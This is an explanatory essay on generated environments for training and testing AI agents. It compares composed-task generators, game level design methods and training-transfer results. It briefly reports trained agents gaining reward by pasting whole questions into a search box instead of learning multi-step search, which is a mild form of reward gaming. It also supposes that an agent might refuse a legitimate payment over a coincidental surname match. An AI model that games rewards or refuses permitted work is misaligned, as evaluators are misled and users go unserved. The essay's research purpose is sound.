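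This scenario has more narrative coherence than the method requires. The venue explains that the hill road closes when snow is forecast, so the weather rule makes sense. One volunteer should not get a message, because he collected his pin at an earlier conference. The same address appears in the calendar, the announcement and a comment from the venue. The scenario also has a long-range dependency, because the agent reads the meetup time in its 21st action and needs it for the invitation in its 45th. A walk between neighbouring services does not guarantee such a link, so here it came from the scenario.

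Of the agent's 46 actions, 30 only listed services and tools or looked up their inputs. Of the other 16, nine only read records and seven changed them. The agent used four of the 15 available services.

Searching for facts was easier. The user already summarises most of the plan in the request and says where to find it. Dara's email names the list with the pin count and the thread with the volunteers' comments. The published log shows three calendar events, three Reddit posts and three lists on the community's site, with little in them to mislead the agent. In this respect, the task resembles version B of the invoice job, where the request indicates what is missing. It does not test whether an agent would notice, among hundreds of messages, a relevant one that nobody had mentioned.

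Even this well-written scenario contains a contradiction at its most important point, the weather forecast. In Ulaanbaatar in January, when temperatures are normally far below freezing, the weather service reports snow at 27.3°C, followed by a day of snow with a high of 34.7°C. Both the number and the word "Snow" can pass a type check, and the agent moves the meetup online as the plan requires. An agent that knew enough about weather to distrust the forecast might stop and ask, and could then fail the task, so knowledge that helps in a coherent world can be a disadvantage in an inconsistent one.

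The generator creates these links for one task only. Dara, the volunteers and the venue belong to the Frostbyte task, and the next task gets new starting records even if it uses the same calendar service. The two tasks need not share people or past events. An agent cannot learn how an organisation works in one task and use that knowledge in the next, the way an employee would.

### Other ways to join the parts

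A generator can also combine faults within one small world instead of combining separate services. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this in a world where an agent provides technical support to a phone customer. Its generator builds tasks from parts, each consisting of functions that create a fault, repair it and check the result. One part, for instance, switches on aeroplane mode, and its repair is to switch it off. The researchers sorted the parts into 15 groups of alternatives. The generator takes at most one part from each group and combines their functions. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the researchers selected 114 for the test.

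Their generator checks that the problem persists until the last repair is complete, so the agent must repair every fault. CompoWorld's two probe conditions do not establish that every visit in a walk is necessary. But one repair need not supply information for another, so adding a fault gives the agent more to diagnose and fix without necessarily creating a cross-environment clue.

The phone world also has side effects of the kind that a product environment excludes. When the agent enables roaming in the company's system, the customer's phone can start to roam. The simulated customer can change things too, for example by restarting the phone. To make this world coherent, people refined the tools, the agent's rules and the task parts by hand, and Barres and colleagues say that extending the test to new areas still relies heavily on experts. They could generate many tasks with little further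 work because they had first built one consistent world, with only four customers and nine phone lines.

*C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from individual tools, using a library of 5,571 from 204 applications. The program picks one to three tools at random, retrieves others with related descriptions, and then draws from the applications in turn so that no single one dominates. A language model writes a request that gives the agent a reason to use most of these tools, then revises it until an automatic check finds that the tools fit and the constraints interact. A constraint might require the agent to confirm a fact in several sources. The dependencies therefore come from the wording of the request rather than from a predefined graph.

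C-World can run these tools on live services, which keep whatever real connections they have. It can also have a language model invent the responses, using a log of the session to keep them consistent. Xi and colleagues tested nine models both ways on the same 50 tasks and reported a rank correlation of 0.883 between the results. Their published scores give this figure for the live ranking after the first turn, but the overall live scores give a correlation of only 0.60. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the simulation seems to reproduce the live ranking better at the start of a task than over its full length.

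*AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji et al., 2026) comes closer to a shared world by merging whole domains, such as a hospital and an insurer. The program looks for people and things that both domains contain and pools their records, so that a hospital patient can also be the insurer's customer. A language model then reconciles the two sets of rules and writes new ones to connect them, which might, for example, allow payment only after a booking is confirmed. Such a rule gives the agent a reason to do things in a certain order, which a hidden code or key would not.

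However, people who appear in more than one domain do not automatically have records that fit together. Sun and colleagues can usually pick suitable records from the existing database for tasks within one domain. For tasks across domains, they found that records satisfying both sets of rules were too rare, so a program creates new ones for each task. The patient may therefore have the right appointment and policy only because the program created them for that task.

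### What composed training shows

CompoWorld's strongest evidence is a training comparison. Yang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,000 successful runs in single environments and another on 1,000 successful runs in composed environments. The training procedure and the number of environments were the same for both. They tested the two models on benchmarks built by others, including τ³-Banking, which covers bank customer support, and AutomationBench, which covers business tasks across several applications.

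| Benchmark | Before training | Single environments | Composed environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 10.65 | 9.62 | 17.53 |
| AutomationBench | 10.33 | 12.83 | 33.33 |

Composed training also did better in the other two comparisons. Because the budget was fixed, this is good evidence that models learn something from composed tasks that they do not learn from isolated ones. However, the comparisons do not show whether the links themselves cause the improvement, because other things change with them. A composed run involves more services and is probably longer, so 1,000 composed runs may contain much more text and a wider range of tools.

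The comparison measures how useful the tasks are for training, not how accurately they test a model. A composed task can teach a model to carry information between apps even if its scores overestimate or underestimate how well the model would perform in an office. This matters for CompoWorld because Yang and colleagues spot-check their environments manually, then rely mainly on training gains to judge overall quality. Those gains show that the environments are useful on average, but individual environments could still contain contradictions such as snow at 27°C.

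More combinations of the same services did not steadily improve scores. With 3,000 training runs instead of 1,000, the AutomationBench score fell from 33.33 to 32.67. The score on SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can use written instructions for specialised jobs, fell from 45.13 to 40.91. The final model, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, beat the original by an average of 9.17 points across eight benchmarks. Its smallest gain was 1.62 points on VitaBench 2.0, which tests personal assistance over long-term interactions with a user. One possible explanation is that models learn little about using a lasting history from tasks that lack one, but a single benchmark could lag for many other reasons.

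Sun and colleagues also found an advantage for cross-domain data, but with a weaker comparison. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.2% on τ²-Bench after training on 5,941 single-domain examples and 79.1% after training on the full set of 11,522, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. On ACEBench-Agent, the larger set made no difference to this model's score and lowered the scores of the two smaller models by 8 and 10 points.

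## What has game level design learnt about variety and meaning?

CompoWorld can draw about 147 billion different sets of five services, but that number doesn't measure how many different situations an agent will meet. Game designers have faced the same problem since Rogue, an early dungeon game that builds new levels for each playthrough. They found that a program can produce endless levels that all feel alike, so they developed ways to measure variety and to give generated places some meaning. With their methods, a generator can also put a clue far from where the player needs it without simulating any history.

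### Measuring a generator's range

*Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (Smith and Whitehead, 2010) argues that people should judge a generator by the variety of its levels, which it calls the generator's expressive range, instead of by how many levels it makes or how fast. To study this range, a researcher chooses measures that describe a whole level, generates thousands of levels, scores each one and plots the scores.

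Smith and Whitehead tried this on Launchpad, their own generator for games in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. Launchpad first creates a rhythm of actions, such as three short hops, and then picks terrain that calls for each action. One of their measures, linearity, describes how closely the platforms follow a straight line. The program fits a line through the midpoints of the n platforms and averages their distances from it:

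linearity = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the height of a platform's midpoint and ŷᵢ is the height of the line at that point. Smith and Whitehead then rescale the result to between 0 and 1. Despite the name, a higher score means a less straight level.

The other measure, leniency, also has a misleading name, because a higher score means a less forgiving level. A gap, an enemy or a fall scores 1, a spring or a crushing obstacle 0.5, a moving platform −0.5, and a jump with no gap beneath it −1.

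Smith and Whitehead generated 10,000 levels with Launchpad and plotted linearity against leniency, dividing the plot into small hexagons coloured by the number of levels inside. A bright patch marks a kind of level that the generator makes often, and an empty area marks a kind it rarely or never makes. The plot showed that Launchpad favoured straight levels. Smith and Whitehead traced this to a small change they had made late in development. Early levels had no recognisable patterns, so they slightly raised the chance that a component would appear again soon after its first use. Several upward jumps in a row form a straight slope, so this repetition pushed the levels towards low linearity scores, which indicate straighter levels.

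The plots also showed that levels with regular rhythms varied more than levels with random ones, so adding randomness to the input can reduce variety in the output. Smith and Whitehead suspect that random timing often leaves too little time for the longer actions, which rules out some of the terrain.

In *Evaluating content generators*, Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis advise choosing measures as far as possible from the generator's own settings, since a plot of the settings can only confirm that the generator applied them. In CompoWorld, the number of services and the number of visits are settings, so a more informative plot would show how many turns each task actually needs, or how many steps separate reading a fact from using it.

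A plot that covers a wide area doesn't show that players notice the variety. Two very different levels can fall in the same hexagon. For example, four gaps followed by four safe jumps average zero on leniency, as does a level that alternates springs with moving platforms. Levels with very different scores can also feel alike. Shaker and colleagues warn that these plots do not prove variety, and that any claim about players' experience needs a study of players. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, add that such measures have had mixed success in predicting quality.

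*Preliminary Poetics of Procedural Generation in Games* (Karth, 2019) gives an example from the space game Elite: Dangerous. The game's generator could build many different space stations, but most were roughly cylinders, and players usually saw them from one end while concentrating on docking, so they missed most of the differences. An agent test can waste variety in the same way. In version A of the Harlow Print task, replacing the chat about football with one about cricket creates a new variant, but the agent has no reason to open the chat.

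### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

The best-known name for this problem is "10,000 bowls of oatmeal", which comes from Kate Compton, who worked on the game Spore. Every bowl has its oats in a different arrangement, but nobody finds the ten-thousandth bowl interesting. The bowls would fill an expressive range plot whose axes measured the positions of individual oats, but they would all land in the same place if the axes measured what a diner would notice.

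Cross (2017), in *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)*, reports Compton's rule of thumb for whether a player would notice that an object is distinct: "Would you write fanfic about this generated object?" Compton also described a simple remedy from Spore, which was looking through as many generated planets as possible and listing the seeds that produced good ones. This was quicker than writing a better algorithm.

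An agent doesn't get bored, but repetitive variants still weaken a test statistically. Suppose a generator makes 100 variants from each of 10 templates, and an agent's results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.3. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 1,000 variants are worth

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 33

independent tasks. A developer who treats them as 1,000 separate tests will be far too confident in the score.

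Rabii and Cook give a mathematical reason why a larger number of variants adds so little. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, together with its input, that produces a given object. A thousand zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. For a generator with N possible outputs and code |G| bits long, the complexity K* of its most complex output satisfies

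log₂ N ≤ K* ≤ |G| + log₂ N

The upper limit holds because the generator's code and a seed are enough to describe any output, and log₂ N bits are enough to pick out the seed. The lower limit holds because there are too few shorter descriptions for all N outputs. Doubling the number of variants raises each limit by only one bit.

By this measure, CompoWorld's choice among 147 billion sets of services carries about 37 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store five letters. Any other difference between tasks must come from further random choices or from knowledge in the generator, which Rabii and Cook equate with the length of its code. A generator that includes a language model has an enormous |G|, so the theorem allows it to produce very intricate tasks. That doesn't guarantee the tasks will be good, because random noise is also complex.

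Boris the Brave (2026), a blogger on procedural generation, shows that a generator can seem more varied when it makes fewer choices. The example program scatters coloured shapes over an image. When it picks the size, shape and colour of each item independently, every image looks much the same. When it first makes a few decisions for the whole image, such as to use mostly moons or mostly red, the images become easy to tell apart, although the range of shapes and colours has not changed. Linking the properties of a shape to each other also helps.

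The same idea could make a generated office both more varied and more coherent. A program that independently draws a supplier, an amount and an approver will produce thousands of versions of one situation. If it instead starts with the company having just merged with another, that one fact could change the approver, leave an outdated policy among the documents and create two records for the same supplier. This office would differ more from the others, and its records would fit together better. Launchpad shows that variety and coherence do not always increase together, because the change that gave its levels recognisable patterns also made them closer to straight lines.

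### Missions before rooms

Early dungeon generators typically dug random tunnels and rooms out of solid rock, then added monsters, traps and treasure. In *Adventures in Level Design* (2010), Dormans argued that this method works for games about fighting and collecting equipment, but not for action adventures such as the Zelda series, where a level needs good exploration, pacing and a story. Levels made this way tend to feel random and lack an overall structure.

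Dormans separates a level's mission from its space. The mission is a graph showing which tasks the player must complete to unlock others. The space is the layout of rooms and connections. One mission can fit many different spaces, and a space can also hold several missions. Dormans generates the mission first and then builds a space for it. In an agent test, the mission corresponds to the dependency graph and the space to the apps and documents.

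The program creates the mission with a grammar, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with others. A simple version has four rules:

- Dungeon → Obstacle + treasure
- Obstacle → key + Obstacle + lock + Obstacle
- Obstacle → monster + Obstacle
- Obstacle → room

The grammar starts with "Dungeon" and keeps replacing the capitalised symbols until none remain. One result is key, monster, room, lock, monster, room, treasure. Each key comes before its lock because the second rule puts them in that order. The same grammar can also produce a single room with a treasure, which makes a poor level. Dormans therefore suggests rules with a minimum length, or a rule that gives every dungeon three acts, with a guardian at the start, a smaller boss and a reward in the middle, and a final boss.

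Dormans's full missions are branching graphs, and the program marks each link between tasks as tight or loose. A tight link means the program must place one element behind the other, such as a reward behind the test that earns it, while a loose link lets it place the element anywhere. The program then works through the mission with a second grammar, adding a suitable piece of the map for each task. It can also close off openings so that a corridor does not accidentally connect the entrance to the final room.

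Loose links let a level use things the player saw much earlier. Dormans analysed the Forest Temple, a hand-made Zelda level where the player meets obstacles early on that only a special boomerang can overcome. The player finds the boomerang halfway or two-thirds of the way through, and then has a reason to remember those obstacles. *Generating Missions and Spaces for Adaptable Play Experiences* (Dormans and Bakkes, 2011) describes disguised locks and keys of this sort as typical of action adventures. TextWorld's chained quests lack this kind of link.

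These grammars save less human work than they seem to. Dormans says that designers have to write them with a clear vision of the particular game, and that the quality of the grammars is critical to the result. *Generative Adversarial Network Rooms in Generative Graph Grammar Dungeons* (2020) mentions a student project that used them to imitate an older Zelda game. The project needed grammars made specially for that game, and it generated new layouts but reused the original game's rooms.

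### A small lock-and-key graph

Suppose a generator builds a house with seven rooms. The player starts in the hall and has to reach the treasure in the vault.

| Room | Entered from | Needed to enter | What the player finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Start | Nothing | Three exits |
| Cellar | Hall | Nothing | A way down to the crypt |
| Crypt | Cellar | Nothing | A red key, and the founder's gravestone with the year of death |
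| Library | Hall | Nothing | A red door to the study |
| Study | Library | Red key | A letter explaining that the vault opens with the year the founder died |
| Gallery | Hall | Nothing | The vault door, with a four-digit lock |
| Vault | Gallery | The year | The treasure |

To check that the player can finish, the program first lists every room that is open without a key or code: the hall, cellar, crypt, library and gallery. It collects what they contain and finds the red key, which opens the study. The study and the crypt together provide the code for the vault. If a round opens no new room before the program reaches the vault, the level is impossible. This check detects a key behind its own lock. It also detects two keys that are each behind the other's lock, which a program would miss if it only checked that no key was behind its own.

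The shortest route for a player who follows the clues takes ten moves between rooms. The player reads the year on the gravestone after move 2, learns from the letter after move 6 that the year matters, and uses it at move 10. Similarly, in version C of the invoice task, the agent might read the chat about the supplier's bank long before it has any reason to think the chat matters.

The reachability check does not create this distance. If the generator put the gravestone in the gallery, the level would still pass, but the player would read the year just before using it. A generator meant to test memory needs a separate requirement for distance. *Graph Rewriting for Procedural Level Generation* (Boris the Brave, 2021) describes how Dormans and Bakkes combine simple rules that create locks and keys with rules that change their order. Together, these rules can build up a complex structure.

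The check also doesn't prove that the player needs every clue. A player who tries any four-digit number seen so far could open the vault after six moves, without the letter. Filling the crypt with other people's gravestones would make this guess less likely to work.

A player who doesn't remember the year on the gravestone has to return from the study to the crypt, and reaches the vault after 14 moves instead of 10. That player fails the level if the limit is 12 moves, but can still finish it if the limit is 14.

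A loop in the map can reduce the number of extra moves. Dormans's 2010 program already joined openings that happened to be close together, and Dormans later designed levels around cycles, in which two routes connect the same places. Suppose the house has a hidden passage from the study down to the crypt. The forgetful player now reaches the vault after 11 moves, only one more than the ideal. But the passage must open only from the study, because otherwise the player could use it to leave the crypt and would never need the red key. The layout of a generated world thus affects how many moves a lapse of memory adds, even when the clues stay the same.

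The code's link to the founder's death gives it some meaning, but a random number scratched on a wall would work just as well. The house lacks background details that would help someone who missed the gravestone, such as a portrait with dates or a family history in the library.

### Events first, causes afterwards

Caves of Qud, a role-playing game set in a strange, distant future, generates that kind of background. Each new game has its own history of ancient rulers, called sultans, which the player can piece together from sources such as inscriptions. Grinblat explains in *Procedurally Generating History in 'Caves of Qud'* that the program generates events and gives them reasons afterwards, rather than fully simulating history.

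The Caves of Qud Wiki's *Sultan history* describes how the program generates five sultans, each with between 10 and 22 events. It starts with the sultan's birth or discovery as a baby, then picks eight events from 17 types, in any order. If one of these kills the sultan, the program adds an event in which the sultan turns out to have faked the death or somehow survived. If none of them puts the sultan on the throne, the program adds one that does. It ends with the sultan's final death. Some facts carry over from one event to the next, so a sultan who gains a relic at a wedding can lose it in a later battle.

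The program takes the reasons from a sultan's themes, such as glass, stars or gambling. In one type of event, a sultan comes across a clan of creatures performing a secret ritual. The clan may welcome the sultan because of an admirable quality, such as a shining face, or turn the sultan away because of a reputation for a particular kind of murder. The program picks a quality that suits the themes, so the sentence reads like an explanation.

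Players infer connections between events. Brinegar, in *Memory Trading*, recounts an example from Grinblat's talk in which a group helps a sultan in one event and its name appears again in another. Players assume that the group had a motive and that the first event led to the second, though the program stored no such link. Brinegar calls this apophenia, the human tendency to see connections between unrelated things.

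Other links in the game are real. Some events can reveal the location of a historic site the player can visit. In *a decade of worldbuilding* (2020), Grinblat describes how players can trade such secrets, including the locations of weapons and other artefacts they need to survive. Because the program creates new secrets for each world, nobody can look them up online, and a model could not have memorised them.

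The game also gives two accounts of each event, and the tomb inscriptions tend to be flattering. In one account, bandits hold a sultan captive for six years, while in the matching inscription he chose to spend those years working among the common people. A player can enjoy the contrast without deciding what happened. But if a test asked an agent where the sultan had been, the verifier would need a record of which account was true, or would have to accept an answer that reported the disagreement.

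### Evidence from players

Few controlled studies have asked players to compare generated levels with hand-made ones, so the case for these methods rests mostly on designers' experience. Smith and Whitehead scored their 10,000 levels without asking anyone to play them. Dormans's 2010 paper presents the grammars and sample results but no player test. A Mario competition that began in 2010 had judges choose the levels they found more interesting, but it compared generators only with each other, not with a human designer.

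Shaker and colleagues recommend asking players in such a study to rank levels instead of rating each one on a scale, because ratings produce less agreement between people and depend more on the order of play. For a fair comparison, the levels also need to be equally long, and players should not know who or what made them.

Even a large study of this kind would provide little evidence about underestimation unless it also measured how well people played. A player may prefer a hand-made level because it is prettier, or because it teaches each skill before testing it. The Forest Temple, for example, lets players practise with a new tool in simple situations before they have to combine it with another. This works well in a game, but a test with the same structure would partly measure how quickly an agent learns.

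### Where players and agents differ

Level design gives good reasons to distrust counts of variants, but its standard of variety has to be adapted for tests. Designers ask whether players can perceive a difference, while test builders need to know whether an agent has to make different decisions. Two offices with different names, products and writing styles are effectively the same test if the agent's task in both is to copy an amount from an email into a payment form. But two offices that look identical can be excellent variants if a single line in the calendar changes who has to approve the payment.

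The more serious difference is that a game can let players imagine connections, because a wrong guess about why two sultans fought does no harm. In a test environment, an agent that guesses wrongly about why two records match may refuse a legitimate payment or use its step budget on an investigation.

Accidental matches are also common when a program draws details independently. Suppose it gives 20 employees and 20 supplier contacts surnames, each chosen at random from a list of 500. The chance that at least one employee shares a surname with a supplier contact is about 55%. In a real company, an auditor might ask whether the two are related before approving a large invoice. If the agent stops to ask the same question, a verifier that accounts only for the planned dependencies will count this as a failure. The generator therefore has to remove such coincidences or record them so that the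 verifier can accept a reasonable question about them.

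## What does variety of environments buy in training?

Variants that would bore a human player can still be useful for training an agent. An agent that practises on only a few levels can memorise them, and its score then reflects memory rather than skill. More levels make memorising harder, so the agent has to learn something that also works on levels it has never seen. Researchers have measured this benefit in simple video games, in larger simulated worlds and, more recently, with language-model agents.

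### Ten thousand levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates each level, varying its layout, appearance and starting positions. The agent sees a small picture of the screen and chooses one of 15 actions.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents from scratch on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, then compared their scores on those levels with their scores on unseen ones. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on unseen ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so one with 10,000 levels had about 20,000 steps on each, compared with two million for one with 100 levels. Yet in many games, beyond a certain number of levels, adding more also raised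 scores on the training levels. The researchers think the mix of levels acted as a curriculum.

In their other experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order, and an episode ended at the first failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learnt almost nothing about the game in general.

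Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels for routine use, although agents trained on that many still overfit a lot in most of the games. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also reports significant gaps between training and test performance in all 16 Procgen games for PPO, the training algorithm that the benchmark's creators used.

### Billions of tasks in one simulator

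Procgen varies the levels of each game but keeps the goal the same. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, varied the goals too. In XLand, their DeepMind simulation, a task combines a 3D world, a game and sometimes other players. The world has a floor layout and a few coloured objects. The game gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Nothing in the world explains why a player would want the sphere, and each new task is unconnected to the last.

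Drawing tasks at random trained the agent poorly because most tasks were too easy or too hard for it at any given moment. The training program tested the agent on each new task and kept the task only if the agent did better than random actions but had not yet mastered it. When the researchers removed only this filter, performance fell by about 65%.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of held-out tasks, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible even for a person. To earn some reward, an agent needs to meet its goal for only one of the 900 time steps in a two-minute task. On a set of hand-written tasks, including capture the flag and hide and seek, the agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900.

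One hand-written world had a target on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it, a layout the generator never produces. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been looking for a ramp, or may just have had a habit of moving objects around when stuck.

DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), adds rules that the agent may have to discover. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between trials but the agent keeps its memory, so what it learns in one trial helps in the next, which is a simple kind of cross-environment clue.

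Researchers compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion. The larger pool led to higher scores on unseen tasks, especially for the larger of two models. But the researchers also found that simple tasks can limit how much a larger model gains, even when the number of tasks stays the same.

They then gave the agent and human players 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with more trials, at a similar pace. The agent failed a few tasks that the people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand, so even 25 billion tasks did not prepare the agent for it. All 30 tasks also used XLand's own objects, controls and physics, so the agent never had to apply its skills in another kind of world.

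### A thousand fictional people

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tested that larger jump with language models. Its program creates 1,000 people in 100 family trees and makes some of them friends. It gives each person details such as a date of birth, job and hobby, then fills in a template to write an article about them. A grammar produces questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", with up to seven links, and a logic program finds every correct answer. No person or language model writes any of this, so adding a question takes almost no extra work.

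This world is more coherent than most collections of parts. All the articles come from one set of records, so they cannot contradict each other about family ties, which have their usual meaning. But no events occur in this world. Nobody changes jobs or falls out with a friend, so one fact never explains another.

The agent starts with only the question. It searches, receives the three best-matching articles, and can continue for up to ten turns. Kabra and colleagues trained four small models on about 55,000 questions, rewarding only the final answer, then tested them on questions about the real world that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives the models' F1 scores before and after training. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

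| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 60.9 | 21.9 → 39.4 | 12.6 → 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 → 64.1 | 24.5 → 44.7 | 16.2 → 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 → 55.8 | 9.4 → 35.9 | 6.8 → 23.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36.1 → 47.6 | 17.9 → 27.2 | 14.1 → 21.6 |

All four models also improved on the other three question sets. Some of the gain may come from learning to use the search tool at all, particularly for Llama, which scored very low before training. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained other copies on 55,000 real questions about Wikipedia as it stood in 2018. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on real questions gave the better average, 56.7 to 52.2, on three test sets that use the same version of Wikipedia. On FRAMES, which uses later articles, the copy trained on the fictional world scored higher, 27.6 to 21.3, in the one training run for which they list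 both scores.

They also used SynthWorlds, a pair of tests whose questions have the same structure but are about real things in one and invented things in the other. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 8 points higher on the real version, presumably because it remembered some of the facts. Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points, while training in the fictional world closed it. A test about an invented world can therefore make some agents, but not others, look weaker than a test about familiar facts would. Training in the fictional world did not close the gap for every model, and Phi-4-mini's grew slightly, from 7.0 to 8.4 points.

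All the training questions were about the same 1,000 people, and the agents did about equally well in a new world of that size, so this transfer, unlike Procgen's, didn't come from having many environments. Procgen's agents were trained from scratch, but a language model starts out able to read and interpret words like "sister". It may need only one world with many questions to learn how to search.

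More variety in the questions did not always help either. When Kabra and colleagues made half the questions comparisons, such as which of two people is older, the models got better at real comparison questions but did not improve overall. Another version added descriptions, such as "the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice". The models learnt to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby or job was often enough to find the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps and transferred less well to real questions.

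### More applications or more data?

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Fara-1.5* that "environment diversity matters more than data volume". Fara-1.5 is a family of Microsoft models that operate a web browser by looking at screenshots. The researchers cite two other papers for this claim and do not test it themselves.

One of the two, *CUA-Gym* (2026), does include a test. Its researchers built imitation web applications and collected successful runs by a stronger model. They then trained three copies of a smaller model on different selections of these runs:

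| Training set | Applications | Runs per application | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Middle | 80 | 38 | about 3,000 |
| Broad | 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

Going from 10 to 80 applications with the same amount of data modestly improved scores on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop test. Doubling the data with the same 80 applications improved them substantially more. If anything, this contradicts the claim in *Fara-1.5*. *CUA-Gym* concludes that more data cannot replace variety, but its design does not show this, because no copy of the model trained on 6,000 runs from only ten applications. Extra data might also help less when there are fewer applications to practise on.

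The other paper, *Gym-Anything* (2026), describes how to turn 200 real programs into environments and fill them with realistic data, such as medical scans and published email collections. The coding agents that did this work often used placeholder data instead, so the researchers had a second agent check the results. In one task, an agent has to find a planet passing in front of a star in real telescope images from January 2016. The images are consistent with each other because they record a real event, so the builder doesn't have to invent consistent data.

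Awadallah and colleagues took similar care over the content of their six synthetic applications, which include email, a calendar and a video service. The email application, for example, holds the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads, regular collaborators and calendar invitations that match. To build each application, people recorded themselves using a website of that kind, a coding agent built a copy, and human reviewers sent the copy back for repair, typically three to five times.

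Awadallah and colleagues built four more such copies, of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, to test whether skills learnt in them carry over to the live web. They trained one model on a small amount of data from unrelated websites and another on the same data plus runs in the four copies. On the live versions of those sites, the first model completed 73.4% of tasks and the second 83.4%. The second model scored higher on every site, despite advertisements, delays and layout changes that the copies lacked.

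This is good evidence that training on a careful copy of a website helps on the original. It does not isolate the value of variety, because the second model had more data as well as more applications, and those applications matched the test. It also does not isolate the value of coherence, which would require a third model trained on the same four copies filled with unrelated records.

### From transfer to measurement

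If an agent does better at real tasks after practising in a generated world, that world must exercise something that real tasks also require. The results from *PhantomEnvironments* are strong evidence of this, because its people and their friendships exist nowhere else. Agents can therefore learn something useful for real work in worlds without a history. CompoWorld's training comparison supports the same conclusion, since models learned more from composed tasks than from isolated ones.

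Even if training in a generated world makes an agent better at other tasks, its score in that world may not equal its score on those tasks. After training in the fictional world, Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.9 on HotpotQA and 27.4 on FRAMES, so its score in the fictional world could not have matched both.

Training can also raise an agent's score in a generated world far more than it raises the agent's ability outside it. The tests of Fara-1.5 allow a rough comparison. Fara-7B, the previous model, trained only on the open web. Fara-1.5-9B learnt partly from runs that GPT-5.4 made in the synthetic applications. All figures are percentages of tasks completed.

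| Test | Fara-7B | Fara-1.5-9B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the six synthetic applications | 18.8 | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 73.5 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 34.1 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| WebTailBench (live websites) | 24.1 | 32.3 | 57.4 |

The new model beat the old one by 53 points in the synthetic applications but by only 8 on WebTailBench. It came within 8 points of GPT-5.4 in the applications it had practised in, but trailed it by 20 and 25 points on the two harder live tests. A developer with only the synthetic scores would think the small model had nearly caught up with GPT-5.4. The tests differ in difficulty and in how they judge success, however, so the gaps do not measure bias exactly.

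A generated test could understate the ability of an agent that has not practised in those applications. Fara-7B scored 18.8 partly because the kinds of application were unfamiliar, since much of what it had learnt came from sites that need no login. Whether the same test overstates or understates an agent's ability can therefore depend on what the agent trained on.

In the fictional world of *PhantomEnvironments*, an agent can earn reward by pasting the whole question into the search box, without learning to break it into steps. A test built from those questions would credit the agent with an ability it lacks. Conversely, a task that every agent fails teaches them nothing, but it may still correctly measure that none of them can do it.

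### How long the tasks were

Even for training, these results provide little evidence about long tasks. Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen to need little or no memory, and agents without memory did about as well as those with it. In Heist, for example, coloured locks and keys are scattered through a maze, but the screen always shows which keys the player is holding, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. Some games also have much harder versions that require memory because the world is larger or the view is restricted.

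DeepMind's second XLand agent needed memory, and it performed better as the researchers lengthened it. But a trial lasts at most 40 seconds, so even 13 trials, the most the researchers report, take less than nine minutes. The agent also repeats the same task in every trial, so it has several chances to notice a rule. In version C of the Harlow Print task, by contrast, the message about the supplier's bank appears only once.

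The questions in *PhantomEnvironments* can have seven links, but each link needs only the answer to the one before, as in TextWorld's quests. Comparison questions require slightly more, since the agent has to remember one person's age while it finds the other's. The agent's searches change nothing in the world, and it never has to remember what it has already paid, whom it has told, or which record has gone out of date since it last looked.

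Fara-1.5 comes closest to ordinary office work, with runs of up to 100 actions. Awadallah and colleagues found that success rates fall as runs get longer. Length may not be the cause, because harder tasks take more actions and a failing agent often continues until it reaches the limit. The models can store a fact, such as a price on an earlier page, and use it later in the run, but overall success rates do not measure how often a task depended on such a fact.

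Training can change the number of turns without changing the task. In *CUA-Gym*, the agent learnt to send several clicks at once when it could predict their results, which shortened its runs by 33 to 45% at the same level of performance. The researchers attribute this to the step budget, which rewarded agents for finishing in time. Someone comparing turn counts before and after training could wrongly conclude that the tasks had become shorter.

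*Qwen-CUA* (2026) treats varied environments, long runs and tasks with a reliable verifier as separate requirements for training data. Even a thousand new applications might give an agent no practice at remembering facts if every task lets it use each fact as soon as it reads it. To learn whether such practice prepares an agent for long work, researchers could train two copies of a model on separate sets of tasks with the same number of steps, where only one set requires the agent to use early facts late in the task. They could then test both copies on long tasks in an office that neither has seen.

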